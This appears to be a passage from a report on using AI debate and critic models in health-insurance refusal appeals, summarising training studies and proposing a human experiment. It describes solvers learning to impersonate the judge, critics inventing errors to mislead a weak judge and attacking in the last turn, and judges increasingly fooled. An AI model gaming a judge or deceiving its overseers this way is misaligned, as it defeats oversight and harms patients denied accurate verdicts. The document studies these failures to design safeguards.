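Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to add text that impersonated the judge, doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

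The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key. The two-point gain from the critic is modest, but the accuracy also lasted as training continued. That matters more in practice, because an insurer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on restraining the critic, which had won almost every exchange in early runs by writing at length. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. This kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right.

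One version of the critic's instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but training produced the same quibbling because the critic got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. A patient who wants a refusal overturned has the same incentive, so asking patients to be fair is unlikely to achieve much. An AI advocate trained to win appeals would probably learn to ignore such a request. Its training should instead reward objections that turn out to be accurate, and should also reward it for correctly telling a patient that a refusal was right.

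A stake does not always lead to dishonesty. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that was an easier way to win. But when they weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge believed them. Whether a challenger's stake leads to useful objections or bluffs may depend mostly on how often the judge can tell them apart.

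In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no protection against judge hacking. This suggests that patients may not be enough as the only critics, because each usually brings only one case, while the insurer's model could learn from thousands.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that trained a Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept improving.

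That might be acceptable for training, because what matters afterwards is how good the solver's answers are. In an appeal, the verdict determines whether the patient gets care, so a debate format that trains a model well could be a bad way to hear the patient's case. The researchers suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Either rule would suit an appeal, but any penalty should fall on the advocate model, not the patient.

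*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that critics gave a similar benefit without any training. The researchers had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and kept the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This made the chosen answers less accurate, but adding a critic removed the effect.

### How the judge affects judge hacking

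The insurer also has to choose the judge that sets the rewards. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the right answer, and there was no critic. The table shows the smaller model's results over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
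| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The wrong answers looked ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

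Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge). Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, but three judges of similar size differed considerably, as the table shows.

It is less clear what determines the speed of hacking. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the greater lead in ability over the model was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times as fast. This counts against the theory that a greater lead makes a judge last longer, but 12 pairings are too few to rule it out. The judges also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, and a modern judge that checks each step may behave differently.

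An insurer should test a candidate judge on audited refusals rather than choose one by its size or its maker's reputation. It should repeat the test during training, because a rising acceptance rate could mean either that the model is improving or that it is fooling the judge.

The insurer's model should also not train against the judge that hears real appeals. Otherwise, it would have practised on that judge thousands of times, while each patient would be facing it for the first time. Training against a different judge is only a partial defence. Wang found that some wrong answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge.

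### An experiment with a real stake

In all these training studies, the critic's stake is a number in a computer program. An experiment with people could test whether a personal stake has similar effects, and whether the facts that only an affected person knows make up for those effects.

The experiment needs cases with known answers. Liu and colleagues used detective stories because each has a definite culprit, but nobody in their debates knew anything the story left out. The researchers could write fictional insurance files, each with a model's refusal, and give the participant who plays the patient one extra fact. In some files that fact, such as a walking distance measured with a frame, would show that the refusal was wrong, and in others it would change nothing.

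They would then assign three things at random:

- **Role.** The participant is the judge, an opponent, a witness or only the initiator of a review. In every role except judge, a neutral outsider decides.
- **Stake.** Half the participants receive $20 if the refusal falls, whether or not it was correct. The others receive a fixed payment.
- **AI help.** Half have an AI advocate and half do not.

This gives 16 groups. Two comparisons would show whether involving the affected party is worthwhile. In the first, a neutral judge hears two models debate the refusal without the patient. The second is deference, or accepting the model's answer every time. Deference needs no participants, and Recchia and colleagues found that it can be hard to beat.

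Each person should take part in only one case, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, so that one debate cannot influence how they handle the next. Judges should give a probability before and after the hearing. The researchers should publish their plan and their rules for excluding participants in advance. Liu and colleagues did this, and excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading too fast.

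To study cases where people stay silent, the researchers could ask every participant at the start whether they would pay $1 to dispute the refusal. They would then send a random half of the cases to a hearing, regardless of the answers. This random audit would produce verdicts even in cases that participants would have dropped.

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but it doesn't show which mistakes people make, so the researchers should separately count wrong refusals that were upheld and correct refusals that were overturned. They should also count the wrong refusals that participants chose not to dispute. Calibration shows whether judges' confidence can be trusted. For example, about 80% of the verdicts that judges rate as 80% likely to be right should be right. Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved calibration compared with consultancy. It also reduced the number of judges who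 switched from a right answer to a wrong one, a number that would be worth recording here too.

### How many people it would take

The experiment should be able to detect a stake that sways judges as much as the rhetorical tricks did in the detective stories, where verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points. Suppose neutral judges overturn 50% of refusals and judges with a stake overturn 58.6%. The number of people needed in each group is

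*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.493 / 0.0074, or about 520 people per group.

Liu and colleagues managed with 369 people in total partly because they applied their tricks to each side in turn. The same approach would work with stakes. If half the judges earned money when the refusal was overturned and the other half when it was upheld, and the effects were equal and opposite, the rates would be 58.6% and 41.4%, and about 130 people per group would be enough. This would show that stakes matter, but measuring how much they reduce accuracy would still require a separate neutral group.

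A sample of 1,040 participants, 65 in each of the 16 groups, would be enough to measure the average effect of a stake across all roles. Testing whether that effect is 8.6 points larger for judges than for opponents would take about 1,040 people in each combination of role and stake, or about 4,200 for those two roles. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for a 15-minute session, the larger study would cost about $19,000, before bonuses and the neutral judges' pay.

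Verdicts on the same file also tend to be similar, so 20 people judging one file provide less information than 20 people each judging a different file. With 20 people per file and a correlation of 0.05 between their verdicts, the requirement of 520 would rise to about 1,010. It is more efficient to use many files with a few people on each.

The mix of cases also matters. If only one refusal in five were wrong, a group of 520 would include 104 wrong refusals, too few to study that error separately. The researchers could use a mix in which half the refusals are wrong, then weight the results to match the real proportions.

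A $20 bonus matters much less to a participant than therapy does to a stroke patient. Offering some participants $2 and others $20 would test whether the effect grows with the stake, but finding no effect at $20 would be weak evidence about stroke patients. The next step could be a trial with real patients that runs alongside the ordinary appeal. If the new scheme could add approvals but not take any away, the patients would have a real stake without giving up any existing right.

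### Results that should stop a deployment

Before using such a scheme, an insurer should run two checks that Elasky and colleagues recommend for debate in general. It should test whether the AI advocate recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge investigates the advocate's claims or merely summarises them. If either check fails, the advocate will probably not make verdicts more accurate.

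The insurer and its regulator should also agree in advance which results would halt the scheme, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Verdicts do more harm through errors than those of a neutral judge, or than deference to the model | Involving the patient in this way makes decisions worse |
| Judges with a stake overturn correct refusals almost as often as wrong ones | The verdicts follow the judge's interest |
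| The judge accepts more of the model's answers, but audits find no gain in accuracy | The model is learning to fool the judge |
| Challenges fall, but audits find as many wrong refusals as before | Patients are giving up |
| Audits of approvals find more errors after each round of training | The model is learning to approve everyone |
| Undisputed errors are much more common among patients who struggle to communicate | The scheme fails the people least able to complain |

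A scheme may be unsafe even if a trial finds no significant harm. With 100 people per group and rates near 50%, the measured difference could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a serious problem. The insurer should have to show that any loss of accuracy is smaller than a limit set beforehand, such as three points. An independent body should hold the audit results and have the power to stop the scheme, since the insurer profits when wrong refusals stand.
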